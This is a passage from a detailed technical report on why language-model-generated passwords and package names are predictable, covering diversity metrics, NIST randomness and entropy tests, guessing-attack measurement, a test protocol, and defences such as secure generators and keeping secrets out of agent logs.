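Churilov had accidentally uploaded the full list of names that all five models invented, so it had been public for most of that time. This didn't noticeably attract attackers. In the main comparison, none of the 87 published names became packages, while two of 101 similar unpublished names did. But with groups this small, the test could reliably have detected only a rise from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent or more.

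The models also recommended at least 23 names that had once belonged to packages with malware records, all since removed from the registries. Attackers may have chosen those names for reasons unrelated to language models, such as similarity to the names of popular packages. A malware record also doesn't always mean an attack. According to OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, researchers seeking rewards for finding security flaws were responsible for between 25 and 41 per cent of the malicious packages added to the public database OSV from October 2024 to January 2025.

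### Blocking false names

Repetition helps defenders too, because they can query the same models and block the common false names before an attacker registers them. A blocklist of the 104 shared names would have covered 42 per cent of the false recommendations in Churilov's test. If the models had spread their errors evenly over all 2,282 names, the same list would have covered less than 5 per cent.

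Registries already block some invented names. PyPI prohibits certain names, and its security team told Churilov that these prohibitions and its naming rules left 41 of the more than 100 PyPI names on the original list open to registration. npm can replace a malicious package with a placeholder so that nobody else can take the name. It also rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones, but this rule didn't stop Eriksen from registering `react-codeshift`.

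Checking that a package exists before installing it, as programmers are usually advised to do, catches an invented name only until an attacker registers it. The check can also fail when no attacker is involved. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of models' inventions and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDFs. That package dates from 2012 and formats text tables, while the user needs `tabula-py`.

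Automated defences can have the same weakness. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a system that checks package names as the model generates them and aims to eliminate false ones. If such a system accepts every name in the registry, an attacker can get past it by registering the invented name first. Spracklen and colleagues therefore consider a list of known good packages, chosen for example by popularity, more effective than a list of all existing packages. Such a list needs constant updating, however, and could reject a sound new package.

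Other defences try to stop the model from inventing names. One is to search for relevant real packages and add them to the prompt. This reduced the rate for Python from 24.7 to 11.5 per cent in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, but made little difference in the Rust study. Spracklen and colleagues also had models check their own recommendations, which reduced the rate from 16.1 to 13.0 per cent for DeepSeek Coder but only from 26.3 to 25.5 per cent for CodeLlama, which tended to accept almost any name as valid.

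Further training on examples without false names worked best. It cut DeepSeek Coder's rate of false names to 2.7 per cent, but the share of standard programming problems the model solved also fell, from 51 to 25 per cent.

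## Measuring diversity and measuring guessability

Most published measures of a model's output describe its variety, but a defender needs to know how often an attacker's guesses would succeed. Some generators get excellent scores for variety even though an attacker could break them immediately.

### Comparing words and meanings

The simplest diversity scores compare wording. Self-BLEU measures how much each answer's wording overlaps with the others'. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) defines n-gram diversity as the number of distinct n-word sequences in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-word sequences. If each password counts as one word, n-gram diversity for n = 1 is the number of distinct passwords divided by the length of the list. Irregular's list from Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.6. Its list from Gemini 3 Flash scores 1, the maximum, although 15 of those passwords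 start with the same three characters.

Such counts also treat one idea in two wordings as two answers. Embedding-based scores are meant to fix this. A separate model turns each text into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The lists are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common.

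The most common embedding score averages the dissimilarity over all pairs of answers. It barely distinguishes between generators that each have many possible answers. If m answers are equally likely and completely unlike one another, two draws differ with probability 1 − 1/m, so the average dissimilarity is 0.5 for two answers, 0.99 for a hundred and 0.999999 for a million. A generator with a million possible passwords and one with 2^98 therefore get almost the same score.

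The Vendi score avoids this problem. Friedman and Dieng put the similarities between all n answers in a table, K, with 1s on the diagonal, and calculate the eigenvalues λ_i of K/n. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities in the formula for entropy:

VS = exp( −Σ λ_i ln λ_i )

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if the answers have nothing in common, 1 if they are identical and about 1.4 if s is 0.8. It can be read as the effective number of completely different answers.

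For passwords, similarity should be 1 for identical strings and 0 for all others, since a nearly correct password doesn't open an account. The eigenvalues are then each password's share of the sample. Claude's 50 passwords have a Vendi score of about 16. If Claude chose evenly among 16 passwords, an attacker's first guess would succeed 6 per cent of the time, but it succeeds about 36 per cent. The score is another form of Shannon entropy, so it has the same weakness.

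*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of measures that give more or less weight to common items. At one extreme, only the largest eigenvalue counts. With exact matching, that version depends only on the chance that the best single guess is right. It equals 1/p_1, or 2.8 for Claude's list, and its base-2 logarithm is the min-entropy of 1.5 bits. But no measure in the family can exceed the number of samples, however good the generator is.

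Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures of diversity in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built sets of 10,000 items that differed in only one respect: the number of categories (variety), how evenly the items were spread over them (balance), or how different the categories were from one another (disparity). They checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly by diversity. On sentences from Wikipedia, Graph Entropy did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Average pairwise distance did only about half as well on these sentences as on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

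No measure responded to only one of the three properties (variety, balance and disparity). This is a problem for security because variety and balance determine how often a guess succeeds, while disparity doesn't. A defender can't tell from a low score whether one answer dominates or many answers merely resemble one another. Embedding models also learn to represent meaning, and a random string has almost none.

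### Counting different answers

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) sort answers into groups instead. Their benchmark, *NoveltyBench*, has 1,100 prompts. They wrote 100 of them, including "Tell me a riddle" and a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, and took the other 1,000 from people's conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answers every prompt ten times, in separate calls at a temperature of 1, and the score is the number of groups among the ten answers.

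Two answers belong to different groups only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. For example, a story with the same plot and new names doesn't count as different. The researchers trained a small model to classify answers this way, using 1,000 pairs they had labelled, and its labels matched theirs on 79 per cent of another 100 pairs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different answers out of ten, and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Smaller models were often more varied. Gemma 2 scored 5.66 with 2 billion parameters and 3.03 with 27 billion, and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored highest, at 6.74. Some of that variety came from low-quality answers. On a second score that also takes quality into account, this Llama model got 2.81 out of 10, below GPT-4o's 3.27. The researchers answered the 100 prompts themselves, and their answers were more varied than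 those of most models.

These results date from early 2025, and newer models are largely missing. A table in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) gives NoveltyBench scores for several Claude 3 and Gemini 2.0 models but none for Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5. More recent work uses the benchmark to test ways of making models more varied. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) reports that a prompting method increased GPT-4o-mini's number of different answers by 28 per cent. That may help with brainstorming, but if a model chose passwords with equal probability, having 28 per cent more to choose from would add only log2 1.28, or about a third of a bit, of entropy.

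A password generator could score very well on this kind of count and still be useless. The half-fixed generator described earlier would produce an average of six different passwords in ten calls, and only one of the 20 models on NoveltyBench scored higher. A generator that chose uniformly at random from only 1,000 passwords would produce ten different passwords in about 96 per cent of ten-call tests.

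### Similarity within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models repeat themselves and whether different models give the same answers. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, putting each request to each model 50 times. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two versions of Qwen once gave identical mottos for a social media page.

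Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a poor baseline for judging a score of 0.8, because most of these pairs answered different requests and so had no topic in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison using answers from 43 of the same models. They looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8.

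Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same request, though not all of it. The same-request pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Neither study has a set of human answers for comparison. (The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* says that the random pairs are only a reference for the scale.)

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time and had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, but the effective number of comparisons, calculated from Shannon entropy, was 6.2. Guessing "river" would be right about four times in five, whereas someone who knew only the effective number might expect to guess right about one time in six. The gap is partly because some answers gave several metaphors.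 Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9.

To be useful, a comparison of two models' passwords has to show whether guesses collected from one model would open accounts protected by passwords from the other. That depends on exact matches, and an average similarity of 0.8 does not show how many there are.

### Testing for uniformity

Uniformity tests come closer to what a defender needs, because they compare the output with an even choice. The chi-square test does this by counting. If O_i is the number of times option i came up and E_i is the number expected from an even choice, then

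χ² = Σ (O_i − E_i)² / E_i

For N equally likely options, the result should be around N − 1. Claude's 50 passwords have 26 that start with G, nine with k and seven with g, whereas each of 70 characters should come first about 0.7 times. Chi-square comes to about 1,100, compared with the 69 or so that a fair choice would give. (Statisticians prefer an expected count of at least five, but a gap this large leaves no doubt.)

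Zhao and colleagues used this test for outcomes such as coin tosses. For numbers between 0 and 1, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which works with continuous values. The first test suits a choice among a few options. To expect each four-digit PIN five times, a tester would need 50,000 calls to the model. For 16-character passwords, that rises to over 10^30 calls, so a tester can apply the test only to parts of the password, such as its first character.

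The chi-square test also ignores the order of the results. A counter that issues every six-digit number once, in sequence, gets a chi-square of 0, the most even result possible.

NIST's SP 800-22, *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators for Cryptographic Applications* (Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues, 2010), takes order into account. It contains 15 tests for long strings of bits. One test counts the 1s, another measures the lengths of unbroken runs, and others search for repeated patterns. Each gives a P-value, the probability that a perfect generator would produce a result at least as unusual. With a threshold of 0.01, a perfect generator fails each test about once in a hundred tries. Passing a sequence that isn't random is the more dangerous mistake, which TU Graz's *Statistical tests for TRNG* (2022) describes as a Type II error.

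A predictable sequence can pass a statistical test for randomness, as the binary digits of π show. The first 100 contain 42 ones and 58 zeros. One test divides the difference between those counts, 16, by the square root of 100 to get 1.6. In 100 tosses, a fair coin gives a result at least that far from zero about 11 per cent of the time, so π passes comfortably. It would still make a very poor key, because anyone can look up its digits.

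Passing all 15 tests doesn't show that a key is hard to guess either. If someone published a million bits that had passed the whole suite and then issued them to every user as a key, the bits would still pass, because the tests examine only the bits and not who has seen them. A chatbot that gave every user the same high-quality random string would pass too.

The SP 800-22 test suite excludes the design and cryptanalysis of generators from its scope. PQShield (2022), a company that sells cryptographic technology, complains that developers still present results from such suites as the only evidence that a generator is suitable for cryptography, and says that SP 800-22 has "no actual role in security evaluation". A failed test is still useful evidence against a generator.

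### Estimating min-entropy

NIST's standard for entropy sources, SP 800-90B, tries to measure unpredictability directly. The simplest of the estimators that Turan and colleagues specify takes the share p̂ of the most common value among L samples and adds a margin for sampling error:

p_u = p̂ + 2.576 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / (L − 1) )

The estimate is −log2 p_u. For Claude's list, p̂ is 0.36 and L is 50, so p_u is 0.54 and the min-entropy is 0.9 bits. This is lower than the 1.5 bits from the raw share because it allows for the favourite, which may be more common than it was in the sample.

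If successive samples may depend on one another, the standard applies ten estimators and keeps the lowest result. Some measure how often patterns recur, and others test how well the previous samples predict the next one. The estimators need a million consecutive samples. The developer must also restart the source 1,000 times and record 1,000 samples after each restart. The restarts expose a source that produces a varied sequence but repeats it each time it starts, as GPT-4o did with its identically ordered lists.

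The estimators suit a physical device that behaves much the same from one sample to the next. A language model's probabilities change with every character of a password, with the wording of the request and whenever the provider updates the model. A tester could join thousands of passwords into one long stream and estimate the entropy per character, but multiplying that by 16 to get a password's total assumes every character adds about the same amount. Irregular's 27-bit figure shows how wrong such a total can be when the characters depend on one another.

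The standard also requires more than data. In a presentation on its 2016 draft, Kelsey, one of its authors, listed other things a developer must supply, including a full description of how the source works and a justification for why it has entropy. An engineer can explain why a noisy diode is unpredictable, but a user of a commercial chatbot can't offer a comparable argument for its output.

### How little a sample without repeats proves

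A tester who collects 200 passwords and finds no repeats may feel reassured. GitGuardian got this result from the GPT-5 models. There are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs of passwords in such a sample, and each was a chance for a match. If c is the probability that two passwords from the generator are the same, then the probability of seeing no matches is roughly

e^(−19,900 c)

This falls to 5 per cent when the collision probability c is about 3/19,900, or 1.5 in 10,000. The sample therefore rules out, with about 95 per cent confidence, only generators that repeat themselves more often than that. An even choice among 6,600 passwords has the same collision probability and just under 13 bits of entropy, compared with 98 bits for a random 16-character password.

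Even 13 bits is optimistic, because the formula treats the pairs as independent, which works only if no password is much more common than the rest. If one password accounted for nearly all the collisions, it would need a probability of about 1.2 per cent to give the same c. About 30 per cent of the time, 200 draws would include that password no more than once, so the generator would often pass.

A safer calculation looks only at the most likely password. If its probability is p, it appears at most once in n draws with probability

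(1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n−1)

For 200 draws, this falls to 5 per cent when p is 2.35 per cent. The sample can therefore guarantee only 5.4 bits of min-entropy, which leaves room for a password that one user in 43 receives. Larger samples help slowly:

| Passwords without a repeat | Entropy they support if all passwords are about equally likely | Min-entropy they support in any case |
|---|---|---|
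| 50 | 8.7 bits | 3.4 bits |
| 200 | 12.7 bits | 5.4 bits |
| 10,000 | 24.0 bits | 11.0 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 37.3 bits | 17.7 bits |

The same calculation gives the number of samples needed to find a weakness. If a model produces its most common password with probability p, a tester needs about 4.7/p calls to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least twice. For a password that appears once in 5,000 calls on average, that is about 24,000 calls.

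Log-probabilities avoid some of these problems. A tester who uses them to find a password with a probability of 1 in 1,000 knows that the min-entropy is at most 10 bits, without waiting for the password to recur.

If every token's probability is available, as with an open model, a tester can prove that the generated passwords have at least a modest level of strength. The tester extends every possible beginning of a password one token at a time, dropping each beginning once its probability falls below 2^−b. Adding tokens can't make a string more likely, so every password with that beginning also has a probability below 2^−b. At most 2^b beginnings of any given length can survive, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If no complete password survives, the min-entropy is at least b bits for that prompt and those settings. (This assumes that the model replies with only the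 password and that each password corresponds to one sequence of tokens.) The search is feasible for 20 bits, which involves at most about a million beginnings per step, but not for 64 bits.

### Measuring by attack

The most direct way to measure how guessable passwords are is to try guessing them. A tester collects passwords in separate calls and splits them at random into two groups. The tester uses the first group to build a guesser, which is anything that produces an ordered list of guesses. The share of passwords in the second group that appear among the guesser's first b guesses estimates guessability, λ(b), for an attacker with that guesser.

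Keeping the groups separate matters because testing a guesser on the data that produced it overstates its accuracy. Zheng and colleagues report a score close to the result of a one-guess attack. It is the share of the most common answer minus the share each answer would have if the choice were fair. Averaged over their text tasks in English, it was 0.57 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.23 for Grok 4 Fast, the lowest of the seven models. However, they use the same 50 draws to find the most common answer and measure its share, so even a fair choice among four options would score about 0.07. That hardly affects the result for Claude, but it would matter for a generator with only a slight bias. If they had chosen the guess from one set of draws and tested it on another, a fair generator would have averaged zero.

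The best method for guessing a password depends on the model that generated it. A list of common passwords works best against a model that often repeats whole passwords, such as Claude Opus 4.6, while a Markov chain like GitGuardian's works best against one that mostly reuses fragments.

Testers don't have to make all the guesses to know how many a Markov chain would need. Suppose it gives a password x the probability P(x). The tester draws n strings s_1, …, s_n from the chain and calculates

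number of guesses before x ≈ Σ 1 / ( n P(s_i) )

where the sum includes only the strings that the chain considers more likely than x. A string with a probability of one in a million would appear n/1,000,000 times on average, so each appearance has to stand for 1,000,000/n strings of that kind. Some tens of thousands of draws can therefore give a rough estimate of a position far beyond the number of guesses a tester could afford to make.

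A tester should report results for several numbers of guesses, because one guess per account, 100 guesses on a login page and ten billion guesses a second against a stolen database are different threats. The tester should also say how many passwords the second group contained. If 100 guesses open none of 200 passwords, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. The same 100 guesses would find a random six-digit code 1 time in 10,000. To show that a chatbot's passwords are as hard to guess, a tester would need to try the attack on about 30,000 of them and open none.

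A successful guessing attack proves that passwords are weak, but they may still be weak if the attack fails, because it tests only one guesser. A guesser that tries common strings, for example, will never guess the output of a counter, which is predictable but never repeats a value. The measured success rate is therefore a minimum, and a cleverer attacker may do much better.

### A test protocol

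None of the studies combines all these methods. The following protocol is a synthesis of them, not an established standard.

1. Test the model as people use it, with its default settings, and record the version, the date, any standing instructions and whether the test went through an app or a programming interface. Other temperatures are worth trying afterwards, but they shouldn't replace the default.

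2. Ask for one password per call and start a new conversation every time. Treat a list of passwords in one response as a separate test.

3. Use several phrasings and languages, and report each one separately, since an average could hide a collapse like Kimi K2.5's in Chinese. The worst result matters most, since an attacker can concentrate on it.

4. Make enough calls to find the weakness that matters, and say what the sample could have missed. With 1,000 calls per phrasing, any password that makes up at least half a per cent of the output will probably appear twice. Publishing the full list lets other people check the patterns.

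5. Build guessers from half of the passwords and try them on the other half. Then try guesses collected with one phrasing on passwords from another, because a real attacker may not know what the victim typed. Passwords from a cryptographic generator should go through the same analysis as a control. If the guessers seem to succeed against those too, there is a mistake in the test.

6. Where log-probabilities are available, search for the most likely complete passwords and report their probabilities. These figures give an upper limit on min-entropy that doesn't depend on which passwords happened to come up.

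7. For a coding agent, count how often it runs a secure generator, and repeat the count for tasks that need a password without mentioning one. Use the record of commands for the count, and check that the generator's output is the string that ended up in the file.

How often an agent uses a secure generator can matter more than any measurement of the passwords themselves. If an agent uses one in a share g of sessions and otherwise makes up a password whose most common value has probability p_1, an attacker's first guess succeeds with probability (1 − g) p_1. If the agent uses the generator 95 per cent of the time and its most common made-up password is as frequent as Claude's, an attacker could get into 1.8 per cent of its accounts with one guess each, which corresponds to a min-entropy of 5.8 bits. Even a test of 100 sessions in which the agent always used the generator would be consistent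 with an agent that skips it up to 3 per cent of the time.

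## Remedies, from prompts to external random generators

Several methods make a model's answers more varied, and some bring its coin tosses close to the right proportions. Most of them do little for passwords, which must be not only varied but also hard to guess for someone who knows the method and can run it on the same model.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The paper by Zhang and colleagues that traces mode collapse to raters' typicality bias also introduces verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of a single joke, and then picks one at random, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

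The idea is that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request. When asked for a joke, it gives one particular joke, but when asked for a distribution of jokes, it gives a plausible distribution, which may resemble the one it learned before tuning. To check this, the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text.

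In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity of meaning as an ordinary request. When a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model wrote poems after preference training, it kept 24 per cent of its base version's diversity with ordinary requests and 67 per cent with verbalized sampling.

Zhang and colleagues say that the method doesn't reduce quality, which is roughly true on average but not for every model. With the basic version, quality scores assigned by another language model fell from 68.6 to 63.7 for GPT-4.1's poems and from 84.3 to 76.4 for Llama 3.1 70B's jokes. A version that spreads the request over several turns avoided the loss for GPT-4.1's poems but not for Llama's jokes.

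Much of the gain from verbalized sampling, which asks for a list with probabilities, comes from asking for a list. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the diversity of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. Simulated dice rolls showed a similar pattern, with a KL divergence from a fair die of 0.93 for single requests, 0.06 for plain lists and 0.03 for verbalized sampling. As in other tests of batch generation, a list can look even because the model balances each number against the ones before it.

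Zhang and colleagues didn't test passwords, but the benefit would probably be small. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 always included its most common password among the five, and a program then picked one of them at random with equal probability. An attacker's first guess would work 20 per cent of the time instead of 36 per cent, so min-entropy would rise from 1.5 bits to 2.3. Even fully restoring the base model's distribution wouldn't be enough, because base models' distributions are uneven too.

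Users can also ask for answers whose probabilities are below a threshold, and lower thresholds produced more varied answers in the tests. But the probability a model states for an answer doesn't limit how often it gives that answer. It could state a probability of 0.01 per cent for a password and still include that password in a third of its lists.

### Filtering a program's coin tosses

In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), Xiao, Zenn and colleagues adapt a classical technique called rejection sampling, which turns draws from one distribution into draws from another by throwing some of them away. To simulate a coin that gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, their version works as follows:

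1. An ordinary program tosses a fair coin.
2. The language model receives a description of the target coin, a description of the fair coin and the result of the toss. It replies T to accept the result or F to reject it.
3. If the model rejects the result, the program tosses again.

If P(x) is the target probability of result x and Q(x) is its probability under the fair coin, the model should accept x with probability

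A(x) = P(x) / ( M Q(x) )

where M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). For a coin that should give 1 three-quarters of the time, M is 1.5, so the model should accept every 1 and a third of the 0s. Accepted 1s then outnumber accepted 0s by three to one.

The researchers tested 101 values of p from 0 to 1, with 100 results for each. When they asked for the result directly, the share of 1s was off by about 20 percentage points on average for all four models. With rejection sampling, the error fell to 5–7 points for Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B, and to 11 points for GPT-4.1-nano. Even a perfect generator would be off by about 3 points with samples of this size.

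Deciding whether to accept a 0 is itself a biased coin toss, which language models do badly, but the filter reduces the effect of the model's errors. If the model accepts 43 per cent of the 0s instead of 33, a ten-point error, the share of 1s drops by only five points, from 75 per cent to 70.

The model may not be choosing randomly. In a published example with this same coin, Llama correctly calculated that it should accept a 0 with probability 1/3. It then wrote that it had no random number generator and rejected the 0 because 1/3 is less than 1/2. If it did that every time, the result would always be 1.

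For a fair coin, the model should accept every toss the program proposes, so the method just returns the program's toss. Likewise, if a program proposes a uniformly random password, the model has no reason to reject it and adds nothing by accepting it.

Xiao and colleagues say that calling a random generator is easier, and that their method is for settings where a model can't use tools. They also point out that the proposals needn't be random, since half the prompts could contain a 1 and the other half a 0. For a fair coin, this would balance the results perfectly, but anyone who knew the order of the prompts could predict every result.

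### Writing a random string first

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) use no outside program. Their prompt tells the model to write a random string and then work out its choice from the string. Models often did this by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of options. For example, the codes for K, x and 7 are 75, 120 and 55, which add up to 250. With three options, the remainder is 1, which determines the option chosen.

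This worked well for choices among a few options. On a task with two unequal options, GPT-4o's distance from the target distribution, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, fell from 0.117 to 0.010. A model that always gave the likelier option in a 70/30 choice would score 0.117. With nine unequal options, the distance fell from 0.290 to 0.034. Results got worse in only one of the 25 combinations of model and task.

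Adding up characters helps because their biases partly cancel. Suppose the model picks a character with an even code 90 per cent of the time, independently at each position. The probability that the sum of n codes is even is

½ + ½ × 0.8^n

This is 90 per cent for one character but only 51.4 per cent for 16. Misaki and Akiba prove a version of this result for any number of options.

Independence is a poor assumption for the strings that models write. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same password in 36 per cent of Irregular's requests. If it repeated one seed string that often, and its other seeds split evenly between two options, the option chosen by the repeated seed would come up 68 per cent of the time.

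A second theorem allows characters to depend on earlier ones, but its guarantee holds only if every character in the alphabet keeps some minimum probability at every step. The common top-p setting breaks this condition by setting the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero.

The requested string is also much like a password generated by a chatbot. One version of the prompt in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) requests exactly 16 characters that "should appear sufficiently complex and unpredictable".

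### Emulating a random generator

Programs often get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which starts from a number called the seed and computes a long sequence from it. A simple kind repeatedly replaces its current number x using fixed constants a, c and m:

x → (a x + c) mod m

The results look random, but the same seed always gives the same sequence.

A strong language model can do this arithmetic in its own reasoning. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) gave models the code of a pseudo-random generator and a seed, but no way to run it. The models had to produce a digit from 0 to 9. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the program's output 94 per cent of the time, Qwen3 8B 97.5 per cent, and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B 21 per cent. The stronger models' numbers were close to uniform, but the models struggled with a more complicated generator that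 required multiplying very large numbers.

The researchers had to supply a different seed for each call, for example by adding a constant to the call number. When the models generated their own seeds, they produced some more often than others, and the bias returned.

A deterministic procedure cannot make a secret harder to guess than its seed. If S is the seed and f the procedure, then

H_min( f(S) ) ≤ H_min(S)

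because the output for the most likely seed is at least as likely as that seed. If GPT-4o chose seeds as it chose numbers from 1 to 100, with 42 coming up 78 per cent of the time, min-entropy would be only about 0.36 bits. An attacker could run the generator once with 42 as the seed and would have the right password 78 per cent of the time, however long it was. Using the number of the call as the seed gives a more even spread, but an attacker can simply count.

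Models are much better at using a random number they are given than at producing their own. Qwen3 32B was given 0.6394 and asked to choose one of seven colours with equal probability. It divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and returned the fifth colour, purple, because the number fell in the fifth part. When given random numbers, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a test of uniformity.

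Putting a random number in the prompt could help an agent that has to be unpredictable but doesn't have to keep a secret. Gu and colleagues had three Gemini models act as a guard that inspects one of four servers, and told them to choose each server with equal probability. An attacker who hits the least-inspected server should succeed 75 per cent of the time against a guard that follows this instruction perfectly. The attacker succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. A program could draw a random number for each inspection and add it to the prompt, but it could just as easily choose the server itself.

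### Can a prompt ever be enough?

Irregular says that the weakness of passwords written directly by a language model is "unfixable by prompting or temperature adjustments". Its temperature test was too small to be conclusive, and it didn't try any of the prompting methods above. The claim about prompting is too strong as a mathematical statement.

A long text sampled from a model can contain enough entropy for a strong key, even if each token is fairly predictable. Suppose the likeliest next token never has a probability above 90 per cent, whatever came before. Then no text of n tokens has a probability above 0.9^n, so each token adds at least 0.15 bits of min-entropy. An ordinary program can concentrate that entropy into a short key with a suitable hash function. By a standard result, the leftover hash lemma, a 128-bit key differs from a uniformly random one by at most

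½ × √( 2^(128 − k) )

where k is the text's min-entropy and the difference is the total variation distance. For a distance of 2^−64, k has to be 254 bits, which takes about 1,700 tokens.

It is hard to show that a real model meets the condition. When GPT-5.2 wrote a password for Irregular, one character had a probability of 99.7 per cent. If every token could be that predictable, the text would need nearly 59,000 tokens. A bound on min-entropy must also hold for the most likely text the model could write, not just the text it wrote, and commercial providers show at most a few of the probabilities.

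Even if extracting randomness from the text worked, it would have no advantage over using the operating system's generator. The entropy in the text comes from the ordinary software that draws the tokens on the provider's computers. If that software starts from a 32-bit seed, text of any length has at most 32 bits of entropy for someone who knows the model and prompt. The provider also handles the whole text and may keep a copy.

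For a 16-character password, Irregular's advice is sound, even though the claim is too absolute. Prompts are most likely to help when they get an agent to run a random generator, but small changes in wording can affect whether it does.

### Training for wider distributions

Developers can also train a model to give more varied answers. In an early example from 2024, *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* fine-tuned models to spread probability over all the valid answers to requests such as one for a random number or a first name. Misaki and Akiba list several methods from 2025. DivPO trains a model to prefer rare but good answers, DARLING adds a learned measure of diversity to the reward, and another method gives a separate bonus for entropy.

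An entropy bonus shows why variety can cost quality. Take the training objective from the typicality account, with its bias α and KL penalty β, and add τ times the entropy of the model's answers, measured with natural logarithms. The best possible tuned model becomes

q(y) ∝ p(y)^((α+β)/(β+τ)) × exp( u(y) / (β+τ) )

If τ equals α, the result is the same as sampling whole answers at a higher temperature. Equally good answers return to their base proportions, but quality counts for less. Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.1, and two answers have the same base probability but differ in quality by one point. The worse answer is about 22,000 times rarer than the better one without the bonus, but only 28 times rarer with it. A larger bonus would spread probability more evenly among equally good answers, but would weaken the quality term further. Methods such as DivPO try to limit this loss of quality by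 encouraging rare answers only when they are good.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trains models to draw single numbers from a stated distribution and uses the random-string prompt as a baseline. Such training could improve simulations and games, where small deviations from the distribution do little harm.

Passwords tolerate much less error, because a model whose output is almost perfectly uniform overall can still produce one string far too often. A later update to the model could also introduce another such string.

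### Leaving the choice to a program

An ordinary program can generate a good password with one line of code. An agent can run `openssl rand`, and Python code can call `secrets.token_urlsafe(32)`, which takes 256 random bits from the operating system.

The agent still has to use the right kind of generator. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python, the models used the ordinary `random` module without setting a seed. That is normally reasonable, but the numbers barely varied between calls, probably because the code environment started from the same seed each time. The researchers then told the models to seed the generator, for example from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro did so and its numbers became much more even, but the Gemini 2.5 models didn't always follow the instruction. Calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers.

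Seeding from the clock is fine for a dice game but not for a password. If the clock counts microseconds, a day has 86.4 billion possible seeds, or about 36 bits. An attacker who knew the day and could test ten billion seeds a second would need less than nine seconds. Python's `random` module is also unsuitable because someone who sees enough of its output can work out its internal state and predict the rest. The `secrets` module avoids both problems, and seeding `random` does not affect it.

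Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls, so that it doesn't start from the same point each time. The operating system's random generator already does this.

Agents also have to use the generator every time. Developers can put a rule in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that many coding agents read, but Irregular considers this secondary to technical controls that prevent or override passwords that an agent makes up. One such control would be a tool that accepts only the name of a secret, such as "database password". The tool would generate the value, store it and return a reference to the agent. An agent restricted to this tool could not supply its own value.

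### Keeping the secret out of the conversation

A randomly generated password can still leak through the agent that requested it. When an agent runs `openssl rand -base64 24`, the password normally returns to the model as text and becomes part of the conversation. That conversation may pass through the provider's servers and remain in logs or in a saved session on the programmer's computer. Anyone with access to those records can read the password, however hard it would be to guess.

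The agent can avoid this by sending the output straight to a file:

`openssl rand -base64 24 > db_password.txt`

The password then doesn't appear in the conversation unless the agent later opens the file. The file also needs restricted permissions, and the programmer has to keep it out of the code repository.

It is usually better to create the secret at deployment, when someone installs the program on the server that will run it. The agent writes a set-up script that calls a secure generator, and the script runs later without the agent. Each installation gets its own secret, so reading the code or owning another copy doesn't reveal it. The script should save the value, since a new signing key at every restart would log everyone out and a new encryption key would make stored data unreadable. If the secret is missing, the program should stop at startup instead of using a default.

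Some agents leave this work to the operator. In Irregular's tests, one agent wrote a configuration file containing a password for Redis, a type of database, and added a comment that it should be changed before use in production. The comment protects only operators who read it and change the password.

### Blocking and replacing bad secrets

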